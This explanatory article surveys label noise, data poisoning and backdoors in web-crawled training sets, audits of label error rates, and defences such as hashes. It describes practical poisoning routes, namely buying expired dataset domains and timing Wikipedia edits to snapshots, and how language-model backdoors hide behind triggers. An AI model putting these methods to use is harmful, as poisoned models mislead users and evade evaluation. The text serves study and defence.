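# Label noise, poisoning and backdoors in web-crawled training data, and how data-cleaning methods find them

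## What kinds of corruption does web-crawled training data contain?

A machine-learning model learns from a collection of examples called a training set. For large models of language and images, most of those examples come from the web. A program called a crawler visits billions of pages and stores copies, and developers select from the copies, but nobody reads the whole selection. Some examples are wrong by accident, such as a photograph with another photograph's caption. Researchers call unintended errors in labels and captions label noise. Other examples may be there because someone wanted a future model to learn from them. Researchers call the deliberate planting or alteration of training examples poisoning.

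### From web page to training set

Web-crawled training data usually comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. Developers turn these snapshots into a training set through a series of steps called a curation pipeline. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most of these steps.

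The Olmo developers began with 104 snapshots, which held 252.6 billion documents, and extracted the text of each page from its HTML. They used a blocklist of addresses to remove spam and adult sites, and simple rules to remove pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols. They also removed pages that a language classifier did not label as English. That left 38.8 billion documents, most of them copies. Removing exact duplicates cut the pool to 12.8 billion, and removing near-duplicates (such as one article under several sites' headers) cut it to 9.8 billion. Deleting long passages that recurred across the pool left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored each document for quality with another classifier, and used the documents' topics and quality scores to draw a final mix with 3.15 billion web documents.

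Other projects order the steps differently. The *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline removes exact duplicates first, which reduces 184.9 billion raw documents to 41.4 billion, and then applies the blocklist, which leaves 39.1 billion.

None of these steps tests whether a page's claims are true. The Olmo quality classifier was trained with chat and question-answering collections as examples of good text and a sample of general web text as examples of bad text. A high score means that a page resembles the good examples, so a fluent page of falsehoods can score highly.

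Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B, a public set of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, from Common Crawl. They searched page code for image tags with alt text, the short description that screen-reader software reads to a blind user in place of the picture. They detected the language of each text, downloaded the images, and dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Finally, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers, to measure how well each picture and caption matched. They discarded English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

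The project's earlier and smaller release, *LAION-400M* (2021), used a cruder check for duplicates, based on web address plus alt text, so the same picture at two addresses counted as two examples. Later curators compare the images themselves. For *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started from 2.9 billion raw pairs, mostly from LAION and COYO, a similar collection, and kept 103.8 million after filtering for resolution, appearance, safety, near-duplication and source. They then used four captioning models to describe every remaining image, because the alt text was short and unreliable.

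One of their examples shows that replacing a web caption can make it more descriptive but also introduce an error. The web caption for a botanical diagram was "31.3 A typical plant body contains three basic organs: roots, stems, and leaves", a textbook figure legend that hardly describes the picture. The new captions describe it, but one lists an "intermodal cell" among the printed labels, apparently a misreading of "internode".

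### Labels that nobody assigned

In older methods of building a dataset, a person looks at each example and chooses a label, but web-crawled datasets usually take the label from nearby content on the page. For an image, this is the alt text, which may have been written for search engines. *MindVL* (2025), a report on training a vision-language model, notes that such text is often irrelevant to the image or factually wrong about it.

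A search query can also serve as a label. Someone who searches for "heron" and files every result under that word has labelled the images without looking at them. Queries also determine what enters a collection. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI gathered CLIP's 400 million training pairs by looking for text that matched one of about 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.

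Language tags come from classifiers, which also make mistakes. Schuhmann and colleagues found 1.27 billion pairs whose language their detector could not identify with confidence, many of them names of products and places.

For language models, the label is the text itself. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that developers first train a model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training treats each token as the correct prediction from the tokens before it, so if a page gives the wrong year for a battle, the model is trained to predict that year.

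### Three models of label noise

Researchers who study wrong labels commonly use three descriptions of how the errors arise, set out in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026).

Uniform noise, also called symmetric noise, is the simplest kind of label noise. Each label is wrong with the same probability δ, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With K classes, each wrong class has probability δ/(K − 1). For example, with ten classes and a noise rate of 18%, each wrong class has a probability of 2%.

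Class-dependent noise lets the probabilities vary with the true class. A dog may pass for a cat more often than a cat passes for a dog. A noise transition matrix T holds the probabilities, with Tᵢⱼ the chance that an example of true class i carries label j. Here is an invented one for two classes:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Dog | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Suppose a crawl yields 900 cats and 100 dogs. On average, 810 cats are labelled "cat" and 90 "dog", while 70 dogs are labelled "dog" and 30 "cat". Of the 840 images labelled "cat", 30 are wrong, or under 4%. Of the 160 labelled "dog", 90 are wrong, or 56%. Most images of each class keep the right label, yet most "dog" labels are false because cats are so much more common. Anyone who knows the noise matrix (the rates at which each class receives each label) and the label counts can solve two equations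 to recover the true counts of 900 and 100. Much of the work in correction methods is therefore estimating the matrix from noisy data alone.

Papers differ in how they lay out the matrix. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts the true classes in the columns, so its matrices are transposed relative to the table above. It also makes the common assumption that each label is more probable for an example of its own class than for an example of any other. The cat-and-dog matrix meets that assumption, but the "dog" labels in that example are still unreliable.

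A common special case is pair noise, where nearly all mislabeled examples from one class are given the label of a single related class. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) describes pair noise as harder to handle than uniform noise because the wrong labels are visually plausible.

In instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the particular example as well as its class. A dim photograph of a dog, for example, is more likely to be mislabeled "cat" than a sharp one. Islam and colleagues produced such errors deliberately by degrading images in controlled ways, having a pool of classifiers label them, and recording the disagreement. Lowering the contrast hid a dog's fur and snout, leaving a cat-like silhouette. Speckle closed the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looked like an 8.

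How much the choice of noise model matters can depend on what the model is used for. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix* cites earlier work in which the class-dependent assumption worked well even when errors varied between examples. Islam and colleagues found failures in two popular training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, that did not appear when comparable amounts of noise came from unreliable raters. These findings are compatible because a single matrix can be good enough for correcting labels but a poor guide to how a method will behave when errors cluster in the difficult images.

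In all three models, the true class is always one of the dataset's labels, but this may not hold for crawled data. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) describes open-set noise, in which the true class is not among the labels. For example, a search for "jaguar" for an animal dataset returns a car, and no animal label would be right.

### Faults outside the label

Sometimes an example has a correct label but a damaged input. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for methods that score training examples, calls this feature noise and simulates it by adding random numbers to the inputs without changing the labels. Web data contains messier cases, such as a blurred thumbnail or a page whose table was turned into a string of digits during text extraction.

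In a mismatched image-caption pair, the caption does not describe the image, though each may be fine on its own. Class-based noise models fit this problem badly because captions do not come from a fixed list of K options. Curators instead use image-text similarity scores such as CLIP's, but Aubin and colleagues found that the standard CLIP score agrees poorly with human judgement on long captions, because CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens.

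### Poisoning, sorted by aim

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts poisoning into three classes by what the attacker wants. Attackers who poison language models can have another aim, which is not named among the three.

Some attackers try to make a model worse in general, which NIST calls availability poisoning. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Damage on that scale shows up in ordinary performance measurements.

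Targeted poisoning changes a model's output for one or a few chosen inputs and leaves its other outputs unchanged. A poisoned classifier might misidentify a single photograph and still pass every routine test.

An attacker can also try to shift a model's beliefs or preferences. Zhang and colleagues trained language models on planted conversations that always favoured one product over its rival, or always gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison. Any user who asks about the subject may get the slanted answer. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) compare this aim to propaganda that reaches users through the model.

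The last aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a string of characters or a small patch on an image. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacker also needs the model to behave normally without the trigger. Standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor.

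The boundaries between these categories are not perfect. Zhang and colleagues also built a "denial-of-service" attack that makes a model produce gibberish. This resembles general degradation, but it happens only after a trigger, so the attack belongs with the backdoors.

### Dirty labels, clean labels and the amount of poison

Poisoned examples also differ in whether a person could spot them. Dirty-label poison has visibly wrong labels. BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to the attacker's chosen class. Clean-label poison has labels that look right. NIST considers clean-label poison the more realistic threat where attackers can submit examples but someone else labels them, as when antivirus software labels uploaded files.

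Backdoor attacks are harder to carry out with clean labels, meaning that the poisoned images are correctly labelled. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that when triggers were added to such images, only one class passed a 50% attack success rate, even at 25% poisoning. Training does little to make a model rely on the trigger if it can already recognise the object, so the attacker must also make the images harder to recognise. Clean labels do help conceal the attack, and *SAGE* (2026) points out that a clean-label example survives an inspection that would immediately expose a flipped label.

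The distinction is less clear in web data. Whoever posts an image usually also writes its alt text, which serves as the label, so they control both. Plain text has no separate label that the content could contradict.

The poison count, which is the number of poisoned examples, is easily confused with the poison rate, which is their share of the training set's examples or tokens. Souly and colleagues planted 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 tokens in all. These made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for their smallest model and 0.00016% for their largest. The rates differ more than twentyfold although the count is the same, so a claim that an attack needs "little" poison is unclear unless it specifies the measure.

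### Scoring a detector

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a cleaning method flags corrupted examples. In the earlier example, 120 of the 1,000 cat and dog images have wrong labels. If a detector flags 150 images and 90 of them are mislabeled, its precision, the share of flagged examples that are corrupted, is 90/150, or 0.60. Its recall, the share of corrupted examples that it flags, is 90/120, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. Flagging every image would give perfect recall, but a precision of 0.12 and an F1 of about 0.21.

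When poisoned documents are very rare, even an accurate detector flags mostly clean ones. Suppose Olmo 3's pool of 9.7 billion documents contained 250 poisoned ones, and a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand. It would raise 9.7 million false alarms, and only about one flagged document in 39,000 would be poisoned.

### Why accident and intent call for different detectors

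A cat image randomly mislabelled "dog" still resembles correctly labelled cat images, so a detector can find it by comparing its label with those of similar images. Random errors also have no feature in common that a model could learn as a rule.

Backdoor examples must share a trigger and point to the same behaviour so that the model learns to connect the two. The nearest neighbour of a poisoned example may therefore be another poisoned example with the same label, so a detector has to look for a suspicious group instead of a single example that doesn't match its neighbours. One method that NIST describes, Activation Clustering, groups training examples by the activity they produce inside the model and looks for a separate cluster. It works better when the poison is a fairly large share of the data, and it failed against clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers.

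The contrast is a tendency and has exceptions on both sides. Dirty-label poison can stand out among its neighbours like any other wrong label, and *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* reports that simple screening found it. Label noise can also be consistent. If dimly lit dogs are all labelled "cat", those examples agree with each other much as poison does. Still, *VDC* (2023), which proposes a detector for both problems, found that existing tools for noisy labels and for poison each worked well only on the problem they were designed for.

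NIST also relays the point that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. For example, a photo agency's watermark that appears mostly on pictures of horses has the same statistical form as a trigger, even though nobody put it there to mislead a model.

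## How common are wrong labels in real datasets?

Most datasets are far too large for people to check every label, so auditors usually look for wrong labels in a random sample or only among examples that a model flags as suspicious. In 2026, however, two teams checked every label in a well-known benchmark.

### Ten standard test sets

The best-known audit covers ten benchmark test sets of images, text and audio. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a method called confident learning to compare the given labels with a classifier's predictions and flag the examples where the two conflicted most. They then showed flagged examples to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw the example next to typical members of the given class and the predicted class, and chose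 one, both or neither. Five workers judged each example, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three chose the given label.

On average the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, but the share ranged from 15 of 100 in MNIST (handwritten digits) to 275 of 307 in AudioSet (sound clips). The resulting error rates range from 0.15% for MNIST to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches, with a mean of 3.3% over the ten datasets. The rate is 5.8% for ImageNet, whose 50,000 validation photographs each carry one of 1,000 class names, and 2.9% for a set of IMDB film reviews. QuickDraw and a set of Amazon reviews had too many flags to check them all, so the researchers estimated the totals from random samples of 2,500 and 1,000 flags.

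All these rates are lower bounds, because the workers saw only examples that the classifier had flagged. To estimate how many wrong labels this missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, about half of them unflagged. The experts spent 67 seconds on each label, compared with the workers' 5 seconds, and judged 16% of the unflagged images to be mislabelled. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so these errors add about 14 percentage points to the overall rate, and the researchers concluded that the true rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. The flags had looked fairly precise, but they caught less than a third of the wrong labels.

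### Labels from searches and web pages

Image collections that keep the labels supplied by the web are noisier than most of those test sets, whose builders took some care over labels. *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification* (Xiao, Xia and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset now known as Clothing1M, which contains a million web images of clothes in 14 classes, a small part of them with verified labels. Comparing the web labels with the verified ones gives an estimated error rate of 38% for the web labels, according to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021).

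The same survey reports that 20% of the labels in Food-101N are wrong. This dataset of 310,000 food photographs was released with *CleanNet* (2017), a method for handling label noise. Its collectors searched Google, Bing, Yelp and TripAdvisor for the 101 dishes in an older dataset. According to *Product Image Recognition with Guidance Learning and Noisy Supervision* (2019), people have verified about 60,000 of the images by hand. A sample that large has almost no sampling error, so any doubt about the 20% is about which labels the checkers accepted as correct and whether the verified images resemble the rest.

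ANIMAL-10N, with 50,000 training images of ten animals, has a much lower rate of wrong labels, 8%. Wei and colleagues warn that its collection process was not representative, so it does not reliably show what an ordinary image search returns.

WebVision is the purest example of using search queries as labels. *WebVision Database* (2017) describes more than 2.4 million images retrieved from Google and Flickr with queries for ImageNet's 1,000 concepts. Most of these images have no verified label to compare with the query, and the survey by Wei and colleagues gives no error rate for WebVision.

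Image-caption datasets such as Conceptual Captions and LAION are even harder to audit, because a caption can be partly right. It may name the object correctly but get the place wrong, or describe the surrounding article instead of the picture. The share of pairs that LAION-5B's similarity filter rejected cannot be used as an error rate, because such a filter can discard an accurate caption and keep one that is wrong about everything except one object.

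### Text in the wrong language

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited the language tags and text in five public multilingual collections, three of which come from Common Crawl. Each collection has a separate corpus for each language or language pair. For 205 of these corpora, 51 volunteers read random samples of up to 100 lines. They marked each line as acceptable, in the wrong language, or not language at all, such as a string of product codes. Where lines came in translated pairs, they also marked wrong translations. Volunteers who did not know a language used dictionaries and web searches, and they were told to be forgiving.

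Of the 205 corpora sampled, 87 had less than half usable text, and 15 had no usable lines in the sample. (When a sample of 100 lines has none, up to about 3% of the whole corpus could still be usable.) Much of the "Shona" text in mC4, one of the Common Crawl collections, was Kinyarwanda, and much of its "Hawaiian" was Twi, a language of Ghana. In WikiMatrix, which pairs sentences from different language editions of Wikipedia, about two thirds of the sampled pairs did not match. One pair put an English sentence naming the British prime minister beside a Dutch sentence naming the Dutch one. In another collection, JW300, 48 of the 417 language codes stood for sign languages, but the files under those codes contained ordinary text, mostly in English or Spanish.

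The share of acceptable text depends a good deal on how languages are averaged. In mC4, 72% of lines were acceptable when every language counted equally, and 93% when each was weighted by its number of sentences. For CCAligned, a collection of translated pairs, the figures were 29% and 54%. The weighted figures are higher because large languages dominate them and have much cleaner text. Eight large languages, all with nearly perfect text, supply over 63% of mC4. The 93% figure is therefore a reasonable guide for someone training a model for English, but not for someone who needs Shona.

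Kreutzer and colleagues call their figures rough estimates. They deliberately included the smallest corpora, so neither average describes a whole collection. The judgements also varied between raters. On a subset of CCAligned, raters who did not speak the language agreed with those who did about 79% of the time on whether a line was acceptable.

### How people get labels wrong

To isolate human labelling errors, Wei and colleagues paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the 50,000 training images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two popular sets of small photographs. They treated the existing labels as correct and published the new labels as CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N.

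For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image with one of ten classes. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and taking the majority vote of the three reduced this to 9%. A deliberately bad version of the dataset uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, and its error rate is 40%. For CIFAR-100N, one worker per image first chose a broad group and then a specific class. Workers chose the wrong group for 26% of the images and the wrong class for 40%.

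These errors are far from uniform. Workers labeled trucks as automobiles, and automobiles as trucks, in roughly 25–30% of cases. Uniform noise, even at the bad version's 40% rate, would move under 5% of a class's images to any particular wrong class. Workers also favored some labels over others. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of each class, but workers used "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. For shrews, pine trees and streetcars, the most common answer was wrong. Taking the majority answer from more workers would not help with such images and might make the labels worse.

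The errors also tend to fall on the same images. If the three workers had each erred independently at a rate of 18%, about 44% of the images would have had at least one wrong label, but only 40% did. This could happen because some classes are hard to label or because some images within a class are. Wei and colleagues tested whether class alone could explain the pattern and concluded that it could not, which makes this instance-dependent noise.

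Their reference labels are not perfect, though. Northcutt's team found that at least 5.9% of the labels in the CIFAR-100 test set are wrong, and Wei and colleagues note that some CIFAR-100 images fit several classes. So some of the 40% of CIFAR-100N labels counted as wrong are defensible answers that differ from the official ones.

### Checking every label

The most thorough audit of ImageNet so far is *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which covers all 50,000 validation images. Seven annotators trained by the researchers studied the classes in related groups and rewrote unclear definitions. They then drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet class and stood out at first glance. Detection and classification models suggested boxes and labels, which the annotators could accept, change or ignore.

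About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) describes an earlier relabelling of 625 classes, which put the share of images showing none of the 1,000 classes at about 5%. A third of all images show objects from more than one class. For the validation set, these numbers replace both the 2021 estimate of 6% and the expert estimate of nearly 20%, although the expert estimate used a different definition of error.

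A complete count has no sampling error, but the annotators can still be wrong. Volkov and colleagues point out that all seven annotators were Europeans without expert training in telling similar species apart, and that the models' suggestions may have influenced them. A second pass through the images was still under way when they published, and they expected only minor changes from it. They make no claim about the training set, whose images differ somewhat from the validation images.

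The other complete audit covers RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, such as letters, memos and invoices. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, not the web, but their labels have a similarly obscure history. Library staff probably assigned them, and nobody published definitions of the categories. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) wrote definitions based on what the categories contained, and seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page against them. The project lead reviewed every label that a student had marked as wrong or uncertain.

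Of the page labels checked, 10.5% were wrong: 5.2% of pages fit none of the 16 categories, 3.8% belong in a different category, and 1.5% fit two or more. The error rate varies by category, from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. On 1,500 pages that several people labelled, Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.74. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce, and 1 means they agree completely.

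The complete count can also be used to check an earlier estimate. In 2023 the same group estimated from a sample of 16,000 training pages that 8.1% were mislabeled and another 1.7% had several valid labels. In the full review of the training pages, 9.0% were mislabeled, or 10.5% counting pages that fit several categories. The difference is small but larger than sampling error can explain. Larson and Leach suspect that reviewers notice some errors only when they read a whole category. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation", and a reviewer has to read many pages in both categories to notice that press releases are more common under "presentation".

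The RVL-CDIP audit also shows when automatic flagging fails. The classifier that produces the flags is trained on the same labels it is meant to check, so it helps only if most errors are scattered. Errors in RVL-CDIP follow a pattern, where 84% of the letters that the audit relabelled are memos. A model trained on such labels learns to confidently classify certain memos as letters. The best published model's predictions match 98.8% of the test labels, which is possible only if they reproduce most of the wrong ones.

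### Preference and instruction data

Developers also train language models on preference data, in which people or other models compare or score candidate responses. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, on five such datasets. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP.

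These figures, which Pan and colleagues present as estimated noise rates, are shares of flagged examples. In the 2021 audit, workers confirmed between 15% and 90% of such flags, depending on the dataset, so no single correction can turn a flagged share into a noise rate. The two highest figures are the most doubtful. A model that cannot predict which of two responses people prefer will contradict about half of the recorded choices, whether or not those choices are mistakes. A rate of 48% could mean that many of the labels are wrong or that people's preferences are hard to predict.

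When a task has a known score, researchers can check human labels against it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that in two sets of human preferences about robot-control tasks, 60% and 55% of the choices contradicted the true reward. Random choices would contradict it about half the time, so these higher rates suggest that people were judging something other than what the reward function measures, such as how smooth a movement looked, although carelessness may also have contributed.

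Recent checks of instruction data (example requests with model answers) are small and mostly concern examples that language models wrote or rewrote. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes a manual check of 30 question-answer pairs from a set of 54,888 that a model had rebuilt from poor originals. Nearly all the questions were clear, but only 60% of the answers were faithful to their sources. With only 30 pairs, the true share of faithful answers could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, and the researchers treat the figure as descriptive.

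*QUEST* (2026), a system for training research agents on synthetic tasks, reports a check of 200 tasks from its final data. Between 96% and 99% passed, depending on the type of task and the criterion. The developers did the check themselves, after filtering out weak examples. Even one failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of around 5%.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

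The table sets the main figures side by side.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Error rate | How auditors measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten standard test sets | Varies by dataset | 0.15–10.1%, mean 3.3% (lower bounds) | Classifier flagged examples; five crowd workers checked each |
| ImageNet validation set | Search queries, then crowd workers | About 12% | Trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images |
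| Clothing1M | Web | About 38% | Comparison with a verified subset |
| Food-101N | Search queries | About 20% | Comparison with a verified subset |
| mC4 | Language classifier | 28% by language, 7% by sentence | Volunteers read up to 100 lines in each of 48 languages |
| CIFAR-10N | One crowd worker per label | About 18% | Comparison with the CIFAR-10 labels |
| CIFAR-100N, specific classes | One crowd worker per image | 40% | Comparison with the CIFAR-100 labels |
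| RVL-CDIP | Probably library staff | 10.5% | Students checked all 400,000 pages |
| HH-RLHF | Human preferences | 39% flagged | Software flags without human confirmation |
| UltraFeedback | Language-model preferences | 6% flagged | Software flags without human confirmation |

It would be easy to take the mean of the third column, and the result would be meaningless. The biggest obstacle is that the auditors do not agree on what an error is, and ImageNet shows how much hangs on this. The counts that Volkov and colleagues published support at least four rates for the same 50,000 images:

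- 5.5% of the images show objects of exactly one class, and it is not the class on the label.
- Adding images with several valid classes, none of which is the given one, brings the total to 8.3%.
- Adding images that show nothing from any ImageNet class gives 12.1%, the rate that the researchers report.
- Adding images whose label is correct but leaves out another class gives 42.6%.

Much of the gap between the 12% of 2026 and the nearly 20% of 2021 comes from how images that fit more than one label are counted. Northcutt's experts counted an image as an error if both the given label and the classifier's suggestion fitted it. Without those images, their figures give an error rate of roughly 9%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a study of how to audit labels with fewer checks, gets a different rate again, 8.09%, from a subset of 30,908 of the new ImageNet records.

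Estimates of the share of ImageNet images with several valid labels depend on how closely annotators look. Five relabelling projects have put it at 11%, 15%, 18%, 22% and 33%. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but stopped when annotators began to zoom in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, because the labels then depended on each person's patience.

Missing labels are a worse problem in object detection, where the annotation is meant to list every object in the picture. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotating the images again added 5% more objects in Cityscapes, 40% more in COCO and 60% more in KITTI. Some of these objects are in regions that the original annotators skipped or grouped on purpose, so not every omission was a mistake. An audit that checked only whether the existing labels were right would miss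 these objects.

Some items are ambiguous under any definition of an error. ImageNet contains a photograph labeled "Saharan horned viper", a snake that non-experts can hardly tell from the American sidewinder. The annotators settled the question with a reverse image search that led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah, but most pictures can't be traced this way. Northcutt's experts, who had researched unfamiliar classes online, still disagreed at first on 23% of their images. When Volkov's team went back to difficult images on which GPT-4o's answer had differed from their annotators' labels, the annotators accepted the model's answer in about half the cases.

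The rate of wrong labels also depends on how the examples were chosen. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of images that models tend to get wrong, and models sometimes "fail" on an image because its label is wrong. Its creators estimated that 14.7% of the labels were wrong but did not describe how they had checked. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) puts the share at 36%, with an uncertainty range of 32–40%, and a further correction raises this to 44%. The two estimates rest on different methods, so the gap between them does not measure the error in the first. Both are higher than the 12% for the ImageNet validation set, as one would expect from how the benchmark's images were chosen.

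## Can an outsider get poisoned content into a training set?

Outsiders cannot edit a developer's training set directly, but they can plant content on web pages that the developer might later collect and keep. Researchers have measured three ways of doing this: buying expired web addresses that a dataset already lists, editing Wikipedia just before it publishes a snapshot of its content, and posting comments on other people's pages.

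### Addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are published as lists of image addresses, without the images themselves. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released CommonPool, which contains the addresses, captions and some technical details for 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that anyone who wants to use the dataset has to download the images from the web again. A list is cheaper to publish than billions of images, and it avoids some of the legal and privacy problems of redistributing them.

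Someone who downloads the images later may not get the pictures the curators saw. When the owner of a domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put new images at the old addresses. Security researchers named this split-view poisoning in 2023. The buyer cannot change the captions, which are stored in the list, but can look for domains whose images already have captions containing the words they want.

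The team examined ten datasets in August 2022 and found lapsed domains in all of them:

| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | Images on expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
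| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. When the team checked COYO-700M on the day it was released, $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the image URLs, and some of the earliest domains had expired in the meantime.

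At 2023 prices, an attacker who bought the cheapest domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. The team needed far fewer in its own test. After it swapped 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M, a model trained on that copy misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of cases.

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the threat depends on whether anyone still does. To find out, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, answering each with an error message. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images under their control, including some from all six domains, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. Of the 2,401 monthly visitors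 for Conceptual Captions 3M, 64 passed this test. Even so, the team counted more than 800 downloads across the ten datasets.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

An attacker can get poisoned text into a training set by editing a Wikipedia article just before it is copied, which is called frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy the live site, so most training sets use the snapshots it publishes, twice a month for the English edition. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo a lot of vandalism within minutes. But if a bad edit is live when the snapshot reaches that article, it stays in the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer removes it from the site a minute later.

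The same team studied this attack without making any edits. A snapshot of English Wikipedia takes nearly a day to make and covers the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could use earlier snapshots to predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An attacker has to edit the article before then, but late enough that volunteers don't undo the change first. In 18 months of past edits, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. The team estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot.

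This result means that an attacker who edits 1,000 articles once each could realistically get about 65 edits into the snapshot. People often describe it as the ability to poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, and *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, puts it in much the same way. But poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would take a malicious edit to every article, and Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would stop an attacker long before that. The estimate does not allow for a persistent attacker, who could get more edits in by repeating those that volunteers undo.

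Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier to poison. The researchers repeated the analysis for 35 other languages, and 22 of them were easier to poison than English. The estimated success rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so an attacker can predict the timing more accurately. Multilingual training sets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Graf and colleagues found that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the large English collection used to train Olmo 3.

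### Hashes and slower snapshots

A well-known remedy for split-view poisoning is for curators to publish a cryptographic hash of each image when they index it. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes the code. Users can then compute the hash of each image they download and discard any whose hash does not match the published one.

Most changes to images are innocent, since sites often resize and re-encode their pictures, but a strict hash check would reject these images too. The team compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with a fresh download from 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. A perceptual hash, which changes little when an image is altered slightly,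 would keep more of them. But attackers can craft an image to match a perceptual hash, so the team did not consider it a real defence.

Two of the ten datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, already came with cryptographic hashes when the team reported the problem, but most of the popular scripts for downloading them did not check the hashes. The maintainers of the two Conceptual Captions sets and all four LAION sets added hashes afterwards. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to the team's domains. The check is optional, and LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional too. According to the team, many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one.

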